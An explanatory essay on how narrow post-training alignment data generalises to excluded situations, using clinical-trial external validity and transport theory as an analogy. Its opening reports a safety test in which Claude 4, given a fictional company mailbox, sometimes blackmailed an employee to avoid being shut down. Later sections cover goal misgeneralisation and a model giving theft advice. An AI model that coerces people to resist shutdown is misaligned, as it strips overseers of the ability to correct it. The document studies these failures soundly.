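# Narrow post-training data and how learned values generalise to excluded situations

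## What alignment data leaves out, and why clinical trials are a useful comparison

Anthropic taught its model Claude 4 good conduct almost entirely through chat. In 2025, it gave the model tools and a mailbox in a fictional company. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that the model sometimes blackmailed the employee who was about to shut it down, using an affair revealed in the emails.

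A language model is a program that produces text by predicting how a passage continues. Developers teach it how to behave in a limited set of situations, and people then use it in many others. Managing email is now an ordinary example. In *Claude can help manage your email inbox, but there are some risks*, Egbon (2026) finds it helpful to give the assistant access to an inbox but warns against letting it send messages without approval. Such uses raise the question of whether the model's good conduct carries over from training. Medicine has long dealt with a similar question, because investigators test a drug on selected patients and doctors then prescribe it to people whom the trial excluded.

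### How a model learns to behave

Training starts with pretraining. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to produce a base model with broad knowledge. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gets better at predicting each token from the ones before it (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). For a sequence x₁, x₂, …, training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

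Post-training is the training that follows and shapes how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to prompts. Reinforcement learning rewards some outputs and penalises others. When it runs on human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score well with that reward model. The detour has a reason, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives: qualities such as politeness or harmlessness rarely come down to one correct answer that a model could copy. The standard formula, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, restate, is

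P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)),

where x is the prompt, y and y′ are the answers, r is the score and σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. So the reward model has to generalise too, from the pairs people compared to the answers it will later score.

Reinforcement learning on tasks replaces human preference with a check, such as the known answer to a maths problem or a test that code must pass. Some of these tasks are agentic, meaning that the model uses tools and acts over several steps. Document training uses ordinary-looking texts about how an AI behaves, including fiction, instead of example conversations. Kutasov and colleagues apply it to a base model before any chat training.

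Only part of post-training data is alignment data, which is meant to teach good conduct. The rest teaches skills, and the split can be lopsided. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents a complete eight-stage post-training recipe from Amazon. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on 9 million examples in six categories, none of which is safety. Nearly 46 per cent of the examples show tool use or agentic coding. Three later stages are reinforcement learning with tools. Only the last stage, RLHF, explicitly evaluates the final answer for harmful content, using 75,815 prompts from a public chat dataset whose recorded answers average under 80 tokens. Chang and colleagues kept agentic prompts out of this stage because the reward model could not grade them reliably, so the model never practised tool use in the stage that graded its answers for harm.

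People often describe the outcome of post-training as the model's values. Here, a learned value means a disposition that an observer infers from conduct across situations, with no claim about inner experience. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) uses a similar notion, in which a system has a goal if attributing that goal helps to predict its behavioural tendencies. The paper also distinguishes tendencies from abilities, since a model may know how to do something harmful and reliably refrain. By this definition, a thousand honest chats are evidence that a model is honest in chat, but calling it honest without qualification also predicts how it will behave in situations nobody has examined.

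### How the data becomes narrow

The narrowing comes from a series of practical choices, starting with where the prompts come from. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, used a language model to label every example in two large open fine-tuning datasets, Tulu and SmolTalk. Tulu's builders combined real user requests with existing skill collections, then filled the gaps with model-written prompts. SmolTalk's builders began with machine-written conversations. Real requests also bring bias. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the people who rate answers have often written the prompts as well. Medical experts, for example, ask niche questions and tend to like the jargon-filled answers they get, so most ratings of jargon come from people who like it.

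Filters then remove more. Djuhera and colleagues found that about a tenth of the requests in both datasets were poor or very poor, meaning unclear or short of context, and their first curation recipe kept only requests with the top rating. That is sensible if the aim is a strong benchmark score from less data, but it also removes the muddled requests that real users send. Chang and colleagues filter by difficulty. For their search stage, they had the model try each question eight times, then dropped the 31.4 per cent it always solved and the 15.5 per cent it never solved, because the model learns nothing from a question when all eight attempts earn the same reward.

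Filtering by language can exclude more than half of a dataset. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) started from 55,507 user messages in OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. Keeping only the English messages left 22,850, and removing duplicates and checking length took out fewer than 800 more. Two other datasets, Tulu and SmolTalk, are 95 and 99 per cent English. They differ more in the number of turns per conversation, as 95 per cent of Tulu's examples are a single exchange, while 70 per cent of SmolTalk's have several turns.

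Tools are especially scarce in the safety portion. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists 4,000 safety examples, which teach the model to refuse unsafe requests, and 822,000 examples of conversational tool use. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's harmlessness training environments were chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues later added tool definitions to some of them, but the tools were never useful for the task and the conversation always included a human user.

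Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that this is typical. They write that current alignment methods mostly compare two text outputs for one short text input. Training agents takes more labour and computing power, and long sequences of actions are much harder to grade. Even developers who make the effort cannot foresee every scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and memory), because customers build their own.

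### Excluded and under-represented situations

Let p be the share of a given kind of situation in the alignment data, and q its share in the deployment mix, the mix of situations that occur when the model is in use. The situation is excluded if it occurs in deployment but has no examples in the alignment data (p = 0 and q > 0). It is under-represented if it has examples, but makes up a smaller share of the alignment data than of the deployment mix (0 < p < q).

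A developer can reweight existing data to correct for under-represented cases, but not for absent ones. Suppose that 5 per cent of the alignment examples are in languages other than English, while 20 per cent of use is. Giving those examples four times their weight, and the rest somewhat less, restores the balance. The last stage of Rufus-Air's training had no agentic prompts, so there is nothing to reweight. Statisticians call this a failure of overlap, the condition that every kind of case in the target also appears in the sample.

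Whether a situation counts as excluded depends on how finely someone sorts situations. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adds safety training for agents, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that a tool returns. The model passes only if it does not call the attacker's chosen tool with the attacker's chosen arguments. If all agentic settings are grouped together, this training means they are no longer excluded. But the mailbox case had no attacker, so it could still be an excluded situation for a model with this training.

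### The vocabulary of trials

In a randomised trial, investigators assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison group, so that they can attribute a systematic difference in outcome to the treatment. Eligibility criteria determine who may enter. Rothwell (2006), in *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, distinguishes internal from external validity. Internal validity requires a design and conduct that rule out bias, so that the result is correct for the patients in the trial. External validity is the degree to which the result holds for people or settings outside the study.

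A trial can have high internal validity but low external validity. Rothwell cites a review of 214 drug trials in heart attack, over 60 per cent of which excluded patients older than 75, although more than half of all heart attacks occur in that age group. Much of the selection happens before any eligibility criterion applies. Rothwell imagines a blood-pressure trial in a hospital clinic, where fewer than 10 per cent of patients with high blood pressure go for treatment. Only one in ten of the hospital's physicians takes part, and mainly sees young patients whose condition resists treatment. The choice of prompt sources similarly narrows a dataset before the first filter runs. A trial of tacrine for Alzheimer's disease also selected patients in a way that resembles the difficulty filter. It first gave the drug to 632 patients, and only the 215 who improved on it went on to the main phase.

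Trialists state benefits in two ways. Say that 20 in 100 untreated patients have a stroke, against 10 in 100 treated ones. The relative effect is a halving, and the absolute effect is 10 fewer strokes per 100 patients. The rate without treatment, here 20 per cent, is the baseline rate, and

absolute reduction = baseline rate × relative reduction.

Among patients with a baseline stroke rate of 4 per cent, the same halving prevents only 2 strokes per 100. Baseline rates differ between trial and clinic. Rothwell notes that trial patients usually do better than other patients, often much better, because their prognosis was better to begin with.

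An effect modifier is a characteristic that changes how well a treatment works. One example is the delay between symptoms of stroke and surgery on a narrowed neck artery. In the European trial that Rothwell describes, the median time from last symptoms to entering the trial was over two months in the United Kingdom and three weeks in Belgium and Holland. The benefit of surgery differed greatly between these health systems, because surgery prevents strokes only if it is done soon after symptoms.

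### Applying the comparison to models

Several writers have brought these ideas to AI, though for other purposes. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, writing from a security company, compares drug trials with safety testing: a trial supports a claim in proportion to its statistical power, and test inputs have to represent deployment. If a model misbehaves on 1 prompt in 100, the chance that n independent prompts all come back clean is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 299. This calculation applies only to prompts from the same pool, so clean results in chats, however many, do not show how the model will behave when it is given a mailbox. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the prompt and its two answers as the treatment and the human rater as the patient. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial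 Intelligence Regulation*, apply external validity to claims about people. They observe that an employer mostly sees the performance of those it hired, and that this evidence does not automatically apply to the applicants it turned away.

None of these works compares patients to situations, or a drug to alignment training. The comparisons below are an argument by analogy, and their usefulness depends on whether experiments on models support them.

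| Clinical trial | Language model |
|---|---|
| Patient | Situation |
| Drug | Alignment training |
| Eligibility criteria | Prompt sources and data filters |
| Target population | Deployment mix |
| Adverse event | Misbehaviour |
| Baseline rate | Rate of misbehaviour without alignment training |
| Effect modifier | Feature of a situation, such as tools, that changes how well the training works |

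As in clinical trials, "adverse event" here means any harm to a patient during the study, whether or not the drug caused it. The last two rows are easy to confuse in practice. If a model misbehaves more often with tools than without, the baseline rate may be higher with tools, or the alignment training may work less well with them. We can tell which only by comparing the model with the same model before alignment training.

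Comparing outcomes with and without treatment is easier for models than for patients. A patient either takes the drug or does not, so nobody sees the other outcome. A researcher who has a model's weights from before and after alignment training can test both versions in the same situation.

The comparison is imperfect because a drug is fixed before its trial begins, whereas training shapes a model's conduct, so choosing different situations produces a different model. Developers select situations for training and again for testing, and a situation can be missing from either or both. The mailbox was missing from Claude 4's alignment data, but Anthropic discovered the problem because the tests included it. When a situation is missing from both, there is no direct evidence of how the model would behave in it, and Kutasov and colleagues concede that their evaluations may fail to detect some scenarios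 in which Claude would take harmful autonomous action. The closest equivalent to giving a drug to patients whom the first trial excluded is a held-out evaluation, which tests a model in situations that developers deliberately kept out of training.

Alignment training also differs from a clinical trial in that all the examples adjust the same weights. Training on one situation can therefore change conduct in others, whereas treating one patient does nothing to the next patient's body, infectious diseases aside. Chang and colleagues warn that for this reason the order of their training stages does not protect earlier gains. When they ran RLHF on an unfiltered set of chat prompts, coding and instruction following got noticeably worse. The spillover can also help. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model trained only for helpfulness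 on a narrow set of examples that followed a written list of principles improved its safety, even in categories that the researchers had filtered out of the sample. Training may therefore affect excluded situations too, by an amount that cannot be determined from the list of training examples.

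## Theory: what a result in a selected sample says about cases outside it

A clinical trial measures a drug's average effect on the patients who took part. If the drug works better in some kinds of patient than in others, the average changes with the mix of patients, even if the drug's effect on each kind stays the same. Statisticians use the term "transport" for applying a result to a different population. They have worked out when this succeeds, and most of their reasoning also applies to a model's rate of misbehaviour.

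### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in every age group. The population of New York is older. To predict the effect there, they take the effect at each age from the trial and weight it by the share of New Yorkers of that age. In general,

effect in the target = Σ q(z) × e(z),

where the sum runs over the kinds of case z, e(z) is the effect that the trial found in that kind and q(z) is the kind's share of the target. The trial's own average uses the sample's shares, p(z), instead. According to Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, differences between people make the two averages diverge only if some people are likelier to enrol than others, the treatment works better in some than in others, and the two are related. A trial that recruits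 in a single city does no harm if the city makes no difference to the drug.

Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, set out the conditions under which the formula is correct. Let S = 1 for people in the trial and S = 0 for people outside it. X stands for the characteristics that sort people into kinds, and Yᵃ for the outcome a person would have under treatment a. One condition is exchangeability:

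E[Yᵃ | X = x, S = 1] = E[Yᵃ | X = x, S = 0].

In words, people of the same kind would do equally well on average, inside the trial or outside it, if they had the same treatment. To transport only the difference between two treatments, a weaker version is enough: no unmeasured effect modifier may also influence who takes part. The other condition is overlap, here in the form that every kind of case in the target has some chance of entering the trial:

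Pr(S = 1 | X = x) > 0 for every x that occurs in the target.

An investigator can in principle check overlap by looking for kinds of people missing from the trial. Dahabreh and colleagues call exchangeability "strong and untestable" because it concerns outcomes that cannot be observed in the trial, so an investigator has to defend it using knowledge of the subject.

Reweighting can fail even when the cases look well matched. Pearl and Bareinboim change their example so that the Los Angeles trial recorded language skills instead of age. Skill has no influence on the outcome, but it is correlated with age, which does. Suppose Los Angeles and New York have the same age distribution, and New Yorkers learn the language younger. The average effect in Los Angeles is then already right for New York, and reweighting it by skill would introduce an error.

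Situations for a language model can also be sorted too coarsely. If the only recorded feature is whether tools are present, Anthropic's harmlessness chats with unused tools fall in the same cell as a model running a company mailbox, and good conduct in the chats may be poor evidence about conduct with the mailbox. Sorting more finely helps with this but makes overlap harder to get, because ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 cells, many of which will be empty.

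### Empty by chance and empty by rule

A cell can be empty because the combination it represents is impossible or because the sample happened to miss it. The two cases look identical in the data, as Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) show in *Positivity*, so only background knowledge can distinguish them. Their example sorts patients by two yes-or-no characteristics. In one of the four resulting groups, all 15 patients took the treatment, so there are no untreated patients to compare them with. It may be that such patients can never go untreated, or that 1 per cent of them do, in which case a sample of 15 would include no untreated patients 86 per cent of the time.

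More data fills only the cells that are empty by chance. Suppose 1 in 10,000 user requests is in Welsh. A random sample of 10,000 requests has a 37 per cent chance of containing none, and a sample of 50,000 has a chance below 1 per cent. But if Rufus-Air's developers had put ten times as many prompts through the filter for their last stage, they would still have had no agentic prompts. A statistical model can also estimate outcomes for a cell that is empty by chance, for example by predicting the outcome for 55-year-olds from slightly younger and older people. This works if the outcome changes smoothly with age.

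Dahabreh and colleagues allow conclusions about people whom a rule excludes only when the characteristic behind the rule makes no difference once other characteristics are taken into account. For example, a trial may have admitted only residents of certain regions, and the investigators may believe that region is unrelated to the outcome. For alignment data with no autonomous tasks, the corresponding belief would be that working alone over many steps makes no difference to how well the training works.

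Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, show what happens when such a belief is wrong. They took a trial comparing two text messages, one offering a home test kit for sexually transmitted infections and the other directing people to walk-in clinics, and deleted the women's data. Among the remaining 1,016 men, 53 per cent of those offered a kit took a test within six weeks, against 21 per cent of the rest. The researchers then estimated the benefit of offering kits at a simulated clinic where 57 per cent of patients were women. Assuming that women would respond as the men did overstated the benefit, which the researchers could confirm from the deleted data. Adding outside information about women gave almost the right answer when the information was accurate, but again overstated the benefit when its direction was wrong.

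They also point out that anyone who leaves the absent group out of the calculation and then applies the result to everybody has assumed that the difference between the groups is exactly zero, so the omission is less cautious than it looks.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer has 10,000 alignment examples, of which 9,000 are plain chat, 1,000 are chat with tools and none are autonomous tasks. The developer measured misbehaviour in all three kinds of situation before alignment training. Since training, it has tested the model only in the two kinds that the examples cover.

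| Situation | Share of alignment data | Share of use | Misbehaviour before training | Misbehaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 90% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Chat with tools | 10% | 30% | 20% | 4% |
| Autonomous tasks | 0% | 20% | 40% | unknown |

If the developer averages over the alignment data's own shares, misbehaviour after training comes to 1.3 per cent. Weighting by use instead gives

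0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × u = 1.7 + 0.2u,

where u is the unknown percentage. Since u can be anything from 0 to 100, the overall rate lies anywhere between 1.7 and 21.7 per cent. Before training it was 19 per cent, so these data do not even rule out that training made the model worse overall.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity like this partially identified, meaning that more than one value of it is compatible with the observed data. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, bound treatment effects in the same way. They estimate the effect where there is overlap, assume the best and the worst everywhere else, and get an interval whose width depends on the share of people without overlap. Here that share is 20 per cent and the interval is 20 points wide. A million more chats would make the estimate of the 1 per cent more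 precise but would not narrow the interval.

Such bounds can still be useful when the gap is small. If autonomous tasks made up only 10 per cent of use and plain chat 60 per cent, the overall rate would have been 16 per cent before training and at most 11.8 per cent after. Training would then have helped even if the model misbehaved in every autonomous task.

To get a single figure for the original mix, the developer has to assume something about autonomous tasks:

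| Assumption about autonomous tasks | Misbehaviour there | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model never misbehaves | 0% | 1.7% |
| Same relative reduction as in plain chat (90%) | 4% | 2.5% |
| Same relative reduction as in chat with tools (80%) | 8% | 3.3% |
| Same absolute reduction as in chat with tools (16 points) | 24% | 6.5% |
| Same absolute reduction as in plain chat (9 points) | 31% | 7.9% |
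| Training has no effect | 40% | 9.7% |
| The model always misbehaves | 100% | 21.7% |

Every row fits the measurements exactly. The relative reduction already fell from 90 to 80 per cent when tools were added, so holding it constant from there is also a guess. If it fell again, to 70 per cent, the overall rate would be 4.1 per cent, and we cannot check that guess against the data either. A weaker assumption is that training does no harm in any situation, which caps the rate at 9.7 per cent. That assumption is less safe for a model than for most drugs, because all the training examples adjust the same weights.

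Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers would rather list threats to external validity than state the assumptions that would permit transport. Listing threats looks prudent and avoids the criticism that an explicit assumption invites. But a developer who publishes 2.5 per cent has already made an assumption, and readers can dispute it only if the report states it. When no assumption is convincing, Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether the proposed action would be justified across the whole range. Whatever u turns out to be, a developer willing to accept 25 per cent misbehaviour could release this model, and one that insists on 1 per cent could not. With a limit of 5 per cent, the decision depends entirely on u.

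### Many policies fit the same training data

The developer in the example could find u by testing the model on autonomous tasks, but the test would not explain why training produced a model with that rate. Each row of the table describes a different model that the same 10,000 examples might have produced.

Many policies, meaning rules for what to do in each situation, fit the same training data but differ outside it. This is called underdetermination. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two settings of a network's weights that both score well on the training data but behave differently in new situations. Which one training produces depends partly on chance, such as the random initial weights, and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others.

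Tests have the same limitation. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls two hypotheses about a model behaviourally equivalent under a set of tests if they predict the same results for everything the tests can observe. No analysis of those results can tell the hypotheses apart, although their predictions may differ on everything else. For example, "it avoids causing harm" and "it avoids writing harmful replies to users" could be equivalent under a chat benchmark, but only the first predicts that the model won't blackmail someone by email.

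The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play the game, rewarding it only for reaching the coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent kept its skills in the new levels but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

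In another of their experiments, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the agent's inductive bias.

Shah and colleagues added a case closer to the step from chat to long tasks. Their agent collected apples in a grid while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields to protect itself. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it had often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps did not have this problem, because they had experienced the game without monsters.

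Language models do this too. The same researchers gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it asked the user for the values of two unknowns before calculating a sum. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was. Their example from a finished product is less certain. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained on human feedback, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have seen few harmful requests in training and learned to be informative whatever the question. But the people rating its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so the training may have rewarded such advice.

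These cases show that goal misgeneralisation happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often because, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, researchers designed many of them to produce it.

### What theory has added since 2025

More varied training is the obvious remedy. When Langosco and colleagues randomised the coin's position in just 2 per cent of CoinRun training levels, the agent became far more likely to go for the coin. This result leaves open whether developers can count on a few examples being enough.

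A high score in training does not in general show that an agent will do well where the mix of levels is different, according to a theorem by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level distinguishing if pursuing the wrong goal there can lose reward under the right one. Let α be the share of such levels in training, and put the total reward in each level on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so on average it loses at most α. Real training stops a little short of the best possible score, by some margin ε, so it can end with this policy if α ≤ ε. Suppose an agent is meant to collect a coin, the coin is in its usual place in 99 per cent of training levels, and the margin is 2 per cent. Training could then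 produce an agent that goes to the usual place and ignores the coin, and it would do badly wherever most levels have the coin somewhere else.

So an under-represented situation can leave the choice of policy as undetermined as an excluded one does. The theorem shows that the wrong policy can pass, but not that training will produce it. The CoinRun result is consistent with the theorem, since that network happened to learn the right goal from a small number of informative levels and another network might need more.

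Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a different training objective, minimising worst-case regret, removes the problem. Regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best policy's score. If an adversary keeps choosing the levels where the agent's regret is highest, an agent that ignores the coin will meet more and more levels where ignoring it lowers its score. Any policy within ε of the best possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible score in deployment, whatever the mix of levels there. In their experiments, existing methods of this type were more robust than ordinary training, though they sometimes failed.

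The proof assumes that the developer can train in distinguishing situations and has a reliable reward in them. An adversary can find a rare situation and make it common, but it cannot choose one that the training environment cannot produce. The need for a reliable reward is also a practical obstacle, as it was for Rufus-Air's developers with agentic prompts.

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) sample requirements as well as situations. Each requirement has its own way of scoring conduct, distribution of situations and threshold for an acceptable score. Exceeding a threshold earns nothing, so excellent manners in chat cannot make up for failure in a rare emergency, as they can in an overall average like the ones above.

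The developer trains the model on some requirements and then tests it on new ones. If the new requirements are independent draws from the whole population of requirements, the test measures how far success in training overstates success in general. For the simplest version of the method, the paper's formula gives 3,506 new requirements and 70,120 test examples as the numbers needed to estimate this gap to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, when violations are scored from 0 to 1. These numbers don't depend on the model's size.

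But this guarantee also depends on overlap, this time in the requirements. If nobody has thought of a requirement for autonomous tasks, none will be drawn, and the guarantee does not cover those tasks. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say their framework leaves two problems open: how to choose requirements that capture what people want, and when learning carries over to requirements outside the training set.

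Predicting what a model will do in an excluded situation would require a theory of which policy training tends to select. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that alignment needs such a theory because most of its methods work by changing the training data, and so affect the model's internal structure only indirectly. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict agents' values from the sequence of training stages alone. It finds that values from early stages persist and can grow stronger later. If language models behave in the same way, their behaviour in an excluded situation may depend more on pretraining than on the alignment data. According to the paper, there is still no principled theory of how a whole training pipeline shapes a model's final values.

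## Clinical evidence: what happened to patients whom trials excluded

Doctors have to prescribe drugs to patients whom the trials excluded before there is a theory of which results carry over. Pharmacy and hospital records show some of what happens to these patients. Patients outside trials are usually sicker than those inside, which changes how much they benefit from a drug even if it reduces their risk by the same proportion. There is much less evidence on whether the proportion is the same.

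### How many patients trials exclude

*Exclusion rates in randomized controlled trials of treatments for physical conditions* (He, Morales and Guthrie, 2020) reviewed 50 studies that had applied the entry rules of real trials to the records of ordinary patients. The studies covered 305 trials in 31 conditions. The median trial would have excluded 77.1 per cent of patients with the relevant condition. The median was highest for asthma trials, at 96 per cent. Among common conditions, it was lowest for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), at 35 per cent. Newer trials did not exclude significantly fewer patients than those of the 1990s.

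These percentages depend on which ordinary patients the researchers used for comparison. ARISTOTLE, an atrial fibrillation trial, would have excluded 32 per cent of consenting patients at one hospital but 71 per cent of patients in one set of primary care records. The true rates may be higher, because He and colleagues used the lowest estimate for each trial and most of the 50 studies checked only criteria that are easy to find in records, such as age and other illnesses. But the estimates with a low risk of bias had a median of 60.8 per cent. Most trials therefore exclude most patients, though the figure of three quarters is less certain.

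Some exclusions are sensible, such as keeping out people who are allergic to the drug, but many lack a good reason. *Eligibility Criteria of Randomized Controlled Trials Published in High-Impact General Medical Journals* (Van Spall, Toren and colleagues, 2007) sampled trials from 1994 to 2006 and, according to He and colleagues, estimated that 84.1 per cent of them had poorly justified exclusion criteria.

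*A literature review on the representativeness of randomized controlled trial samples* (Kennedy-Martin, Curtis and colleagues, 2015) covered 52 studies in cardiology, mental health and oncology. In 37 of them, the researchers concluded that trial samples did not represent ordinary patients or that differences between the two groups might limit how far the results applied. Patients outside the trials were often older and had more illnesses, and in cardiology they were also more often women.

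But a high exclusion rate does not prove that a trial's result fails to carry over. One of the 52 studies found that a heart attack trial's rules excluded 84.5 per cent of patients in one registry and 90.6 per cent in another, yet Kennedy-Martin and colleagues class the study's conclusion as favourable to generalising.

### Spironolactone after RALES

Spironolactone is a drug that blocks aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys keep salt and get rid of potassium. Blocking it helps patients with heart failure, whose bodies tend to accumulate salt, but it also leaves more potassium in the blood. Too much potassium in the blood, called hyperkalaemia, can be fatal.

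In 1999, the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES) showed that Aldactone improved survival in severe heart failure, cutting deaths by about a third according to the University of Dundee's *Study offers reassurance on commonly prescribed drug* (2010). The trial had excluded patients with marked renal impairment (poor kidney function), who were also likely to have the most trouble getting rid of extra potassium. Two of the studies that He and colleagues reviewed estimated that RALES would have excluded about 75 per cent of heart failure patients.

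Doctors took up the result quickly. *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study* (Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues, 2004) linked prescriptions to hospital records for more than 1.3 million people aged 66 or over in Ontario. It followed those recently in hospital with heart failure who were taking ACE inhibitors, standard heart drugs that can cause life-threatening hyperkalaemia when combined with spironolactone.

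| Per 1,000 patients in Ontario | 1994 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone prescriptions | 34 | 149 |
| Hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Deaths associated with hyperkalaemia | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Juurlink and colleagues estimated that there were 560 more admissions for hyperkalaemia and 73 more deaths in hospital during 2001 than earlier trends predicted. The estimate for deaths is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 27 to 120). They found no significant fall in readmissions for heart failure or in deaths from all causes.

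The timing makes the drug a likely cause, because prescriptions jumped immediately after the trial appeared. Total deaths did not fall, but that is weaker evidence that the drug worked less well than in RALES. Between 1994 and late 2001, the share of these patients taking spironolactone rose by 11.5 percentage points. If the drug cut each new user's risk of dying by a third, total deaths would have fallen by only about 4 per cent, which a study of trends could easily miss. So the drug may have worked as well as it did in RALES while also causing harm that was rare in the trial's selected patients. The provincial rates cannot show whether this happened, since they combine patients who were eligible for RALES with patients it would have excluded.

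### Tayside and the dispute over monitoring

The Canadian findings did not match what researchers in Scotland saw in their own practice. In *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity*, Wei, Struthers and colleagues (2010) studied Tayside, where the health service covers about 400,000 patients. The number taking spironolactone doubled, from 1,018 in the first half of 1999 to 2,067 in the second half of 2001. Hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia stayed very low, with three in the first quarter of 1995 and two in the last quarter of 2001.

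With so few admissions, chance could hide a real increase, so the blood tests are more informative. Among patients who took ACE inhibitors and had recently been in hospital with heart failure, spironolactone use rose from 19.8 to 70.1 per 100 between early 1999 and late 2001. Over the same period, the rate of potassium readings above 6 millimoles per litre, the study's threshold for hyperkalaemia, fell from 9.9 to 6.9 per 100.

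Milder rises in potassium did become more common, which suggests that doctors were catching the problem early. Of the 578 patients on spironolactone whose potassium went above 6 between 1995 and 2001, 78 per cent stopped the drug and another 6 per cent reduced the dose. In the University of Dundee's announcement, Tom MacDonald, the senior researcher, credited low doses and careful monitoring. The counts in the article imply about five potassium tests per patient in each half-year, both before and after the surge in prescribing, so testing kept up as the number of patients doubled.

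Critics on the BMJ's page for *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity* (2010) objected that the Tayside study included younger people, who are at lower risk, whereas Juurlink and colleagues had studied only older patients who had been in hospital with heart failure. They also thought that the Tayside study's six-month intervals were too coarse and that it had not adjusted for other differences between patients. They added that a scheme introduced in April 2004 paid British family doctors to do the same blood tests, so the growth in testing might have had little to do with spironolactone.

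The point about payment does not explain the results up to 2001, because testing had already doubled by then. The point about patients is stronger, although Wei and colleagues reported separately on patients recently hospitalised with heart failure. They also acknowledge that they studied only one region and did not adjust for other risk factors.

The critics' most important argument is about the patients whom RALES excluded. Among the Tayside heart failure patients who developed hyperkalaemia, 76 per cent had an earlier blood test showing high creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function. The critics took this as support for the Canadian warning, because the trial had provided no evidence about such patients. The 76 per cent figure is not enough to calculate the added risk, which also depends on how many patients without hyperkalaemia had high creatinine. But together with the way the drug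 acts, it makes it very plausible that kidney function affects the risk of harm.

The two studies are compatible, because a drug can be dangerous to patients with weak kidneys where doctors react late and much safer where they test often and stop the drug in time. We can still only guess that monitoring made the difference, because Ontario and Tayside may also have differed in doses and patients' ages, and neither study assigned monitoring at random. Safety under good monitoring also would not show that excluded patients benefit from the drug. In 2017, 18 years after RALES, Tseng, Liu and colleagues, in *Effect of spironolactone on the risks of mortality and hospitalization*, still called spironolactone's risks and benefits in advanced kidney disease unsettled.

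### Patients outside trials start from a different baseline

Spironolactone is a single case, and people remember it because it went wrong. To find out whether patients outside trials generally differ from those inside, researchers can use every trial's records of serious adverse events. Investigators must report any death, hospital admission or other grave event during a trial, whatever its cause. If the participants are typical, they should have these events about as often as other people of the same age and sex with the same disease.

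Hanlon, Butterly and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing trial representativeness using serious adverse events*, compared the number of serious adverse events in 483 drug trials (636,267 participants) with the number expected in routine care. They used the records of 2.3 million people in Wales to calculate the expected number for each trial, then divided the observed number by it. A ratio of 1 means that participants had as many events as similar patients in routine care.

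The median ratio across 21 conditions was 0.60, meaning trial participants had six serious events for every ten predicted from the Welsh records. The ratio was 0.27 for dementia and 0.87 for inflammatory bowel disease. In 12 conditions it was clearly below 1. In three it was above 1, but the intervals were so wide that the difference could be due to chance.

These ratios mostly reflect the patients rather than the drugs, since the treatment and comparison groups in the trials had similar rates of serious events. Multimorbidity (having two or more long-term illnesses) is part of the explanation. For 125 trials, Hanlon and colleagues had data on individual participants and used the medicines each participant took to estimate how many other illnesses they had. Adjusting for this number moved the ratio closer to 1 in most trials, but it usually stayed below 1.

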